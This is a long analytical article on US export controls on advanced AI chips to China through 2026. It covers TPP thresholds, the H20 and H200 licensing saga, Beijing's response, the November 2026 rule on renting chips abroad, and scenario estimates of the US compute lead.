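Washington loosened its export controls on advanced AI chips a month after Dunnmon and colleagues published a proposal that would have kept them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the strongest chip of its previous generation, to approved Chinese customers. Until then, the best American AI chip made for China was the much slower H20, which Washington had blocked in April and allowed again in July. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology, while opponents say they supply the one thing Chinese developers lack, computing power. Few H20s or H200s have reached mainland China since the spring of 2025, mainly because Beijing has discouraged companies from buying them.

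### How American rules rate a chip

Export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations in their data sheets, so TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

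The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* gives the H20's speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 148 trillion 16-bit ones. Its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length, is therefore 2,368. The H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware, so it performs up to about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a TPP of up to about 15,800.

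A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Weaker chips also need one if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, is too high. The density limit is 1.6 for chips with a TPP above 2,400 and 3.2 for those between 1,600 and 2,400. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so its processor had to be larger than 740 square millimetres to stay under the 3.2 limit. Nvidia used the H100's processor, which measures about 814 square millimetres, and disabled 41% of its cores, according to the Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*.

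TPP takes no account of memory. The H200 contains the same processor as the H100 and has the same TPP, but it has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory where the H100 has five, and a faster type, as the Institute for Progress explains. The table also includes two Huawei chips and Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip in a comparison by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

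| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 8.0 |

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which makes it good at generating text. If a model uses 40 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 40 gigabytes from memory and perform about 80 billion operations for each token. The H20's memory can deliver the parameters 100 times a second and the H100's 84 times, so the H20 is faster with a single user. At 100 tokens a second, the H20 uses less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity.

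Servers process many users' requests together, so reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H100 becomes faster at about 44. In practice, the chip must also read each user's stored conversation separately, so when conversations are long, reading from memory remains the limit for larger groups too.

SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth, 1.19 times the H100's, accounts for nearly all of that lead. The Institute for Progress repeated SemiAnalysis's figure in 2025. In a small test described on the technical site BestHub, with a 13-billion-parameter model and 16 requests at a time, the H20 was only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 overall. It took longer to begin an answer but then generated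 it faster.

The thresholds date from a time when companies used most of their computing for training, and TPP is a reasonable guide to training speed. Then reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, and the reinforcement learning behind them, made inference much more important. DeepSeek's methods particularly suited the H20, because a mixture of experts saves far more arithmetic than memory. Cheap open models also gave Chinese companies models worth running on a large scale. By April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock.

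### From the H20 ban to the H200 offer

The Institute for Progress argued that those H20 orders were already illegal under a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, so the buyers could have complied only by splitting their orders among nearly 500 small clusters. Soon afterward, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it much the same. From then on, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

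The Trump administration reversed course in July 2025 and promised to grant licences. In August it announced that it would take 15% of the revenue. At the end of that month, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the previous quarter, but thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the next one if "geopolitical" issues were settled.

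Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of its November earnings call. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, compared with the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had ordered in the spring. China's internet regulator had informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new orders and had summoned Nvidia over alleged security problems, as Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení* reported, citing the *Financial Times*. Beijing then stopped its largest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Beijing claimed that Chinese chips were now just as capable, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews. That was true by total processing performance (TPP), on which the Ascend 910C scores about five times as high as the H20. The gap was smaller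 or reversed in use, because the Institute for Progress put the 910C at about 60% of the H100's inference speed.

In December, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it gives a buyer twice as much TPP per dollar. The offer reduced the TPP gap between the best chip available to Americans and the best one Nvidia could export to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. It excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes the decision to officials' belief that managed sales could slow China's drive to develop its own chips without giving up the American lead.

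The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into law on 15 January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips, and they now review each application on its merits. The exporter must certify that:

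- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the sale will not take factory capacity from chips for them;
- the buyer is not military and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment before it leaves the country;
- total exports of the model to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received.

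The last condition is looser than it sounds, because it counts every H200 that American customers have received since the chip's launch. If they had bought a million before moving on to Blackwell, China could still buy half a million.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips into the United States, pay a 25% duty and export them again, as JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. Trump proclaimed the duty the day after the Bureau released its rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

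Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for any chip at least as capable as the H20. The committee passed it 42 to 2 in January, and by July the Senate Armed Services Committee had included it in its annual defence bill, Forkast reported.

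### What Beijing did with the offer

Chinese officials spent the winter deciding how many H200s to let in. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed, and considered making each buyer explain why it could not use a Chinese chip instead. They also considered requiring buyers to take a fixed proportion of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, Bloomberg reported that officials would allow commercial use but bar the chip from the armed forces, sensitive agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure (Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*). The following month, Reuters reported that China had licensed the purchase of 400,000 chips, according to Domino Theory. Nvidia received orders and restarted the production it had wound down.

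By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) says that the companies pulled back after guidance from their government. Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States, a route that lets Washington collect its duty. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May, but the company said the same month that it had largely conceded the Chinese market.

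In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that chip shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reports that Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 chips in August, for use only in Hong Kong. By November several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, two people told Reuters (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

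On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* puts Nvidia's sales of these chips in the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion. Washington had restricted the renting of American chips abroad the day before Kress's statement, but the H200 already faced problems in China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

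Two days later Mast published normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Almost a third of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as backing China's military. The records, dated 11 May, list the chips as approved but not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

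The table compares these quantities with the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same processor.

| Stage | Chips | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell, December to May | 3.4 million | 3.9 times |
| Washington approved | 879,000 | equal |
| Beijing reportedly licensed, February | 400,000 | 45% |
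| Waiting in Hong Kong, November | 600,000 | 68% |
| Nvidia's sales, August to October (estimate) | about 64,000 | 7% |

The last row assumes a price of $37,500 a chip, a third of what unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking in October. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with that row, because 600,000 chips at the same price would cost $22.5 billion, more than nine times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of that stock as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

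As of December 2026 the January rule still permits the sales, but Nvidia has no plans to make any.

### Whether the sales would keep China dependent

Kessler argued that selling the chips "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them. Huawei would then lose customers and the experience it gains from them, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis.

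As the sellers' argument predicts, Chinese buyers wanted far more H200s than either government allowed. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are weaker and need no special approval from Washington. The orders are the best evidence for the sellers' argument, though Beijing can easily prevent delivery, as the H20 orders of 2025 showed.

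The argument fails with Chinese regulators, who foresaw the dependence and chose to limit it. In July, according to The Information, officials told companies that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. This is nearly the reverse of American policy from 2023 to 2025, which allowed the sale to China of a chip suited to inference but blocked those suited to training. Beijing wanted American chips only for training, which Huawei's chips do badly, and reserved the larger inference market for Chinese makers.

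American policy also gave Chinese companies little reason to rely on Nvidia. Washington stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, each time after Chinese companies had bought large numbers. Because these companies have prepared for a third cutoff, the threat of one is now less effective.

### Whether bans speed up Huawei

Huang has argued for years that shutting Nvidia out of China helps its Chinese competitors. He says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. The zero describes sales when he spoke in January, since foreign companies still supplied more than half of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that controls work for long. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe.

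Huawei has made real progress since 2022. Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing much faster than that of their foreign rivals, which grew 13% a year, and could catch up within a generation unless American controls on high-bandwidth memory prevented it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT now matches the H20's memory bandwidth.

However, Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Its output depends on Chinese factories and the supply of memory, and banning Nvidia's chips increases neither. Bans probably help Huawei more through software. DeepSeek's engineers spent months making their models run well on Ascend chips, and might not have done so if they could have bought all the Blackwells they wanted. Unrestricted H200 imports would have reduced that benefit, but Beijing protected Huawei from them even without a US ban.

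The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is the weakest of the three. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion of revenue for the quarter to July 2026 and forecast $108 billion for the next, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China. The $2.4 billion it then earned from licensed Hopper chips is about 2% of that forecast. In the July quarter, Nvidia made an operating profit of $64 billion after operating expenses, including research, of $8.2 billion. It could fund its research without Chinese sales even if China became the $50 billion-a-year market that Huang describes.

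### What the chips would add to China's compute

Opponents of the sales base their case on China's shortage of chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimated that American buyers would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as Chinese buyers in 2026 if the United States exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* put the advantage at between 1.2 and 6.7 times if H200 exports were unlimited. The figure depends on Chinese demand and on how many developers switch to 4-bit arithmetic, which runs faster than 8-bit on Blackwell chips but not on Hopper chips such as the H200.

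Licensing records allow a more realistic estimate than assuming unlimited exports, which were never on offer. Epoch AI forecasts that American buyers will get about 18 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly 20 times what Huawei will make. Delivering all 879,000 approved chips would cut that ratio to 10, and delivering the 3.4 million that companies applied for would cut it to about 4. The approved chips alone would have doubled the supply China gets from Huawei. They would need about 1.2 gigawatts of electricity, which China has to spare.

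The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 3.3 times 4,800, the level at which every data-centre chip needs an American export licence. Opponents of the sale often say the chip exceeds the threshold by almost ten times, but they are using a TPP of 1,600, the lowest figure in the rules, which applies only to dense chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot close the gap by itself. If it is right, Chinese companies would use the H200 alongside domestic chips, not in place of them. The applications and the unofficial prices suggest the same, because buyers would not pay triple for an older chip if they had enough domestic ones.

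Opponents of the sales are also right that better software makes each chip more valuable. But software gains that both countries share make American chips more valuable too, so this strengthens the case against selling mainly for people who worry about China's absolute capabilities rather than its position relative to the United States. Efficiency has not reduced China's demand for hardware, since H200 prices tripled during a year in which the cost of running a model fell several-fold.

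The opponents' fears have mostly not come true so far, more because of Beijing than because of the conditions in the January rule. If Chinese regulators released the chips in Hong Kong, China would immediately gain the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's yearly output.

### Who gains from each policy

Nvidia has the most to gain from selling, and Huang lobbied for months before Trump's decision. Nvidia can probably sell all its advanced chips outside China, but the H200 is an older product, and access to the Chinese market would let Nvidia sell it for longer. The Institute for Progress warns that H200s and Blackwells compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity. When that capacity is short, making H200s for China means making fewer Blackwells for other customers, which is hard to reconcile with the certification that exports will not take capacity from American customers.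 The US government would also gain up to $600 million from a 25% duty on $2.4 billion of chips.

American AI laboratories gain from an export ban because it holds back their Chinese rivals, a point Amodei's critics could raise over DeepSeek. A ban could also leave more of Nvidia's output for American buyers. Anthropic became a direct partner of Nvidia in November 2025, according to Longport. In China, Beijing's restrictions help Huawei and other chipmakers, while the companies that build models face higher prices and slower training.

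## The November 2026 rule on renting American chips abroad

While Beijing was turning away H200s, Chinese companies were renting better American chips in other countries. Export controls barred sellers from shipping advanced chips to China or to Chinese companies, but did not clearly bar a Malaysian company from buying the same chips, keeping them in its own building and selling a Chinese customer time on them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this practice, known as remote access.

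### How renting escaped the controls

Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether a chip that stays in Malaysia but is used by a customer in Beijing is "for" that customer, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). BIS had also published general advice that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology.

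The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Large numbers of chips went to South-East Asia. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, ranked Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers moved some of these chips to China, and many others stayed in data centres with Chinese tenants. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants.

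China's largest technology companies were among the customers. Miller (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that ByteDance rented from several data centres in the region and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with one in Japan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted tighter rules, and some analysts thought that Chinese companies' dependence on rented chips would give Washington leverage.

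### What the rule requires

BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, an unusual statement that suggests a dispute inside the administration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

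The rule's main provision applies everywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to export or transfer an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, if it knows the chip is going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes.

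The H100's rating is 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. A data centre can therefore rent out 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. The newer the chip, the fewer it can rent out:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Most a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
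| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 racks |

DeepSeek trained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. With 757 H800s, the run would have taken nearly five months. A model the size of Kimi K3 would be impractical to pre-train on 222 GB300s. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of them could do it in five days, so 222 would take about three years.

The limit is looser for inference (answering users' requests), because TPP ignores memory and the links between chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* found that the best GB300 rack setup produced about 17 times the output of the best H100 setup with 8-bit numbers. If that ratio holds chip for chip, the 216 chips in three GB300 racks can do the inference work of about 3,700 H100s, nearly five times the number of H100s with the same total TPP.

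BIS adds together the chips at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share workloads. A company therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing a training run among small sites, because sites working on the same run would count as linked. It might still be able to answer users' requests from several unconnected sites, each below the limit.

Sellers have to find out who rents the chips, and BIS expects them to collect the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a violation. The data centre is liable too, and needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers an intermediary that trains a model on the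 chips and supplies it to a Chinese company.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get permission to continue. BIS will judge each application case by case and hasn't said what criteria it will use.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. McGuire presumes that Brazil is on the list because of data centres planned for ByteDance. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without waiting for a BIS licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Both face the same 12 million limit on what they rent to Chinese customers.

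The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. According to McGuire, these companies must now apply for a licence if the chip is made on a process of 14 nanometres or finer, as most modern phone chips are. ChinaTalk cited a *Financial Times* report that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

One gap that could weaken the limits on renting is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or suggests products, provided that the chips do nothing else. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance. The chips that rank TikTok videos can also train a language model, so how much the exemption weakens the limits depends on how closely BIS checks what the chips are used for.

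The other gap is that the rule does not apply to chips in the United States, because they have never left the country. McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their renting from Johor to Northern Virginia unless Commerce acts. American data centres should have room for them. SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese companies' overseas leasing to reach nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, and American data centres to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But the Chinese companies would compete with American ones for sites that already have power, and American officials could watch them more easily.

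### Whether the Commerce Department has the power

BIS regulates exports of goods and technology, but renting a chip does not send it to the customer. When The Information reported in August that a rule was coming, a Baker McKenzie lawyer said it was "widely acknowledged" that Commerce could not enforce a rule on remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026).

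BIS tried to get around the problem by regulating what happens to the chip. The exporter needs the licence, and BIS treats a data centre's switch of a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer", which export law covers. This argument is strongest for new shipments, because BIS has long set conditions on how buyers may use what Americans export. It is weaker for chips already installed, which do not move or change owner when a new customer logs in. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that licences for existing operators would lift.

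BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the agency's authority to cover access to chips through cloud services. A company that challenges the rule can ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power. BIS can reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have. The bill has some support in both parties but will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

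BIS also says that the 2023 rule already imposed part of the ban, by requiring a licence if a Chinese company was to be the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. BIS invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS's interpretation holds, the government could penalise deals that the companies involved thought were legal.

The history mostly weakens BIS's position. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS would have had little reason to limit the warning to those uses if serving a Chinese customer was enough to break the rules. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the White House under Biden, says that regulations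 like this on remote access "didn't exist at all". Still, a chip bought so that one Chinese tenant can use it all day is hard to distinguish from a chip bought "for" that tenant, so a data centre with a single Chinese customer would probably have the weakest defence.

The rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments for 60 days and may revise it. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 18 January 2027. Other lawyers say 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday.

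### How much compute China could lose

Estimates of the rented share of China's compute are rough. ChinaTalk puts it at a fifth, replacing an April estimate of more than a third. The Institute for Progress estimates that nearly a quarter is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (Mint, 2026, reprinted from *The Economist*).

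The institute also estimated that, without the rule, China's total would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site. Renting would supply 43% of the growth, so the rule threatens China's plans more than its present capacity.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays China in reaching a given amount of compute. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which are big enough to train leading models. Rented chips make up a third of the compute in those clusters, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, ChinaTalk's headline figure, would therefore require the rule to stop slightly more than half of the rented compute.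 Licences, middlemen and the exemption for recommender systems could all reduce that share.

The rule will hurt smaller Chinese laboratories more than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones. Even so, Tencent's president has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Smaller laboratories have no such reserves and must keep releasing new models to raise money. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip to early 2027 or later. A White House official had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in Thailand, and a person familiar with the company said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

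Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the rule to matter most for pre-training, where Huawei's chips are weakest. American labs' measures against distillation should have a quicker effect, because they interfere with the later training stages that improve models between major releases.

China has ways to reduce the rule's effect. Middlemen could lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing could release the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Some chips may also still be smuggled in, although Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November, and Nvidia said a week later that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

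### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how far ahead in compute the United States would be under two policies. It compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, one in which China expands its chip production and one in which it struggles to. The last column below shows Chinese compute, calculated from Rhodium's ratios, with the American total set at 100.

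| Policy | Chinese chip production | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030 (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Expands well | 7 times | 3 times | 33 |
| Transactional | Struggles | 7 times | 5 times | 20 |
| Strict | Expands well | 12 times | 5 times | 20 |
| Strict | Struggles | 12 times | 17 times | 6 |

By 2030, American policy and Chinese factories affect Chinese compute about equally. Strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 units, and successful factories add the same amount. The ratios are rounded, so the match may be less exact.

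The table can also be used to test Huang's argument that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Suppose he is entirely right, and Chinese chipmakers succeed under strict controls but would struggle without them. The American lead in 2030 is then 5 times under either policy, and strict controls give the larger lead in 2027. Huang's case therefore has to rest on the years after 2030 or on the source of China's compute. Under strict controls, China's 20 units would come mostly from Chinese chips that Washington could not cut off.

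A 12-fold lead in 2027 looks like the most that enforcement could achieve. Rhodium says that strict controls would double the lead that year from 6 times to 12, which means halving China's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips would supply about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027 and that smuggled chips supply about a fifth now. To halve the total, Washington would have to eliminate nearly all of both within about a year, and it cannot switch off smuggled chips already running in China.

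Rhodium thinks a muddled middle course is most likely. Trump has to weigh Chinese retaliation, and technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. Beijing would keep building its own chip industry whatever Washington did.

### Why AI that improves AI raises the stakes

How much these ratios matter depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Developers have used models for years to write code and make better use of chips. Rhodium describes a spectrum that ends with models building their successors without human help. This is not yet possible but may be getting close.

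If AI systems did most of the research, a laboratory with more chips could run more of them and test more of their ideas, and the resulting better models would do better research. Suppose that software efficiency would normally double every eight months in both countries, Epoch AI's estimate of the usual pace, but that AI speeds up American research by half. After two years, American software would be 22.6 times as efficient as at the start and Chinese software 8 times. A 7-fold American lead in chips would have become a lead of nearly 20 times in effective compute.

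That calculation assumes that American developers keep their discoveries to themselves. If Chinese developers could copy every method six months late, the software advantage would stop growing at about 2.2 times. It would also grow more slowly if new ideas became harder to find, or if experiments needed the chips running the AI researchers. Ideas have spread quickly so far, but discoveries that a model makes inside a company's own systems might be easier to keep secret.

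Dario Amodei connects this prospect to export controls in his October 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks AI poses an existential threat and wants companies to develop it more slowly. But if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. A larger lead gives Americans more time for safety work. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to slow its most advanced work and that OpenAI and other competitors pledged similar measures. Trump dismissed the warnings as "a hoax", and Beijing called them "fearmongering".

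Huang and other technology executives see recursive self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. If they are right, there is no date after which a lead becomes permanent, so being ahead in 2027 matters little more than being ahead in any other year, and steady sales to China look more attractive.

Rhodium's title refers to what each party gives up. Beijing gives up American chips, supporters of strict controls give up Chinese revenue and some of their own speed, and opponents of those controls give up tighter restrictions. According to Rhodium, each party plays down what it gives up.

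*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, raises a different objection to Amodei's argument. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, each gain can become a reason to seek another, and the slowdown meant to justify the controls may never start. Amodei could answer the objection by saying how many months of lead would be enough.

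### What faster software does to a compute ratio

A ratio of chips can be turned into months if one knows how fast the leaders are moving. The compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and software makes each unit of compute about 2.8 times as productive, so effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. The time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position is then:

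lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

For a ratio of 16, this gives 12.6 months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress found a similar lead of about 13 months from a 16-fold advantage in training compute. The institute estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months.

The next table applies the formula to Rhodium's ratios, treating them as ratios of training compute and leaving out distillation. It is therefore better for comparing the columns than for predicting dates. In the faster cases, software efficiency doubles every four months instead of every eight, which raises growth in effective compute to 40-fold a year.

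| US lead in chips | Lead at today's pace | Faster software, shared by both countries | Faster software, with the US keeping a private twofold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 7 times | 9 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 times | 11 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 17 times | 13 months | 9 months | 11 months |

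When both countries share faster progress, the lead gets shorter in time but the ratio stays the same. With a 12-fold lead in chips, an American laboratory that wanted to pause for safety work would have about 8 months, compared with 11 at today's pace. The Chinese models would still be just as far behind in ability, because more happens in each month. The gap in ability would matter to someone who fears a military disadvantage, while Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on the number of months.

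The table also shows that the choice between Rhodium's policies matters less than the ratios suggest. If Chinese chip production struggles, strict enforcement raises the US lead in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times, but that adds only about 6 months at today's pace, or about 3 if distillation still lets Chinese labs recover half of that time.

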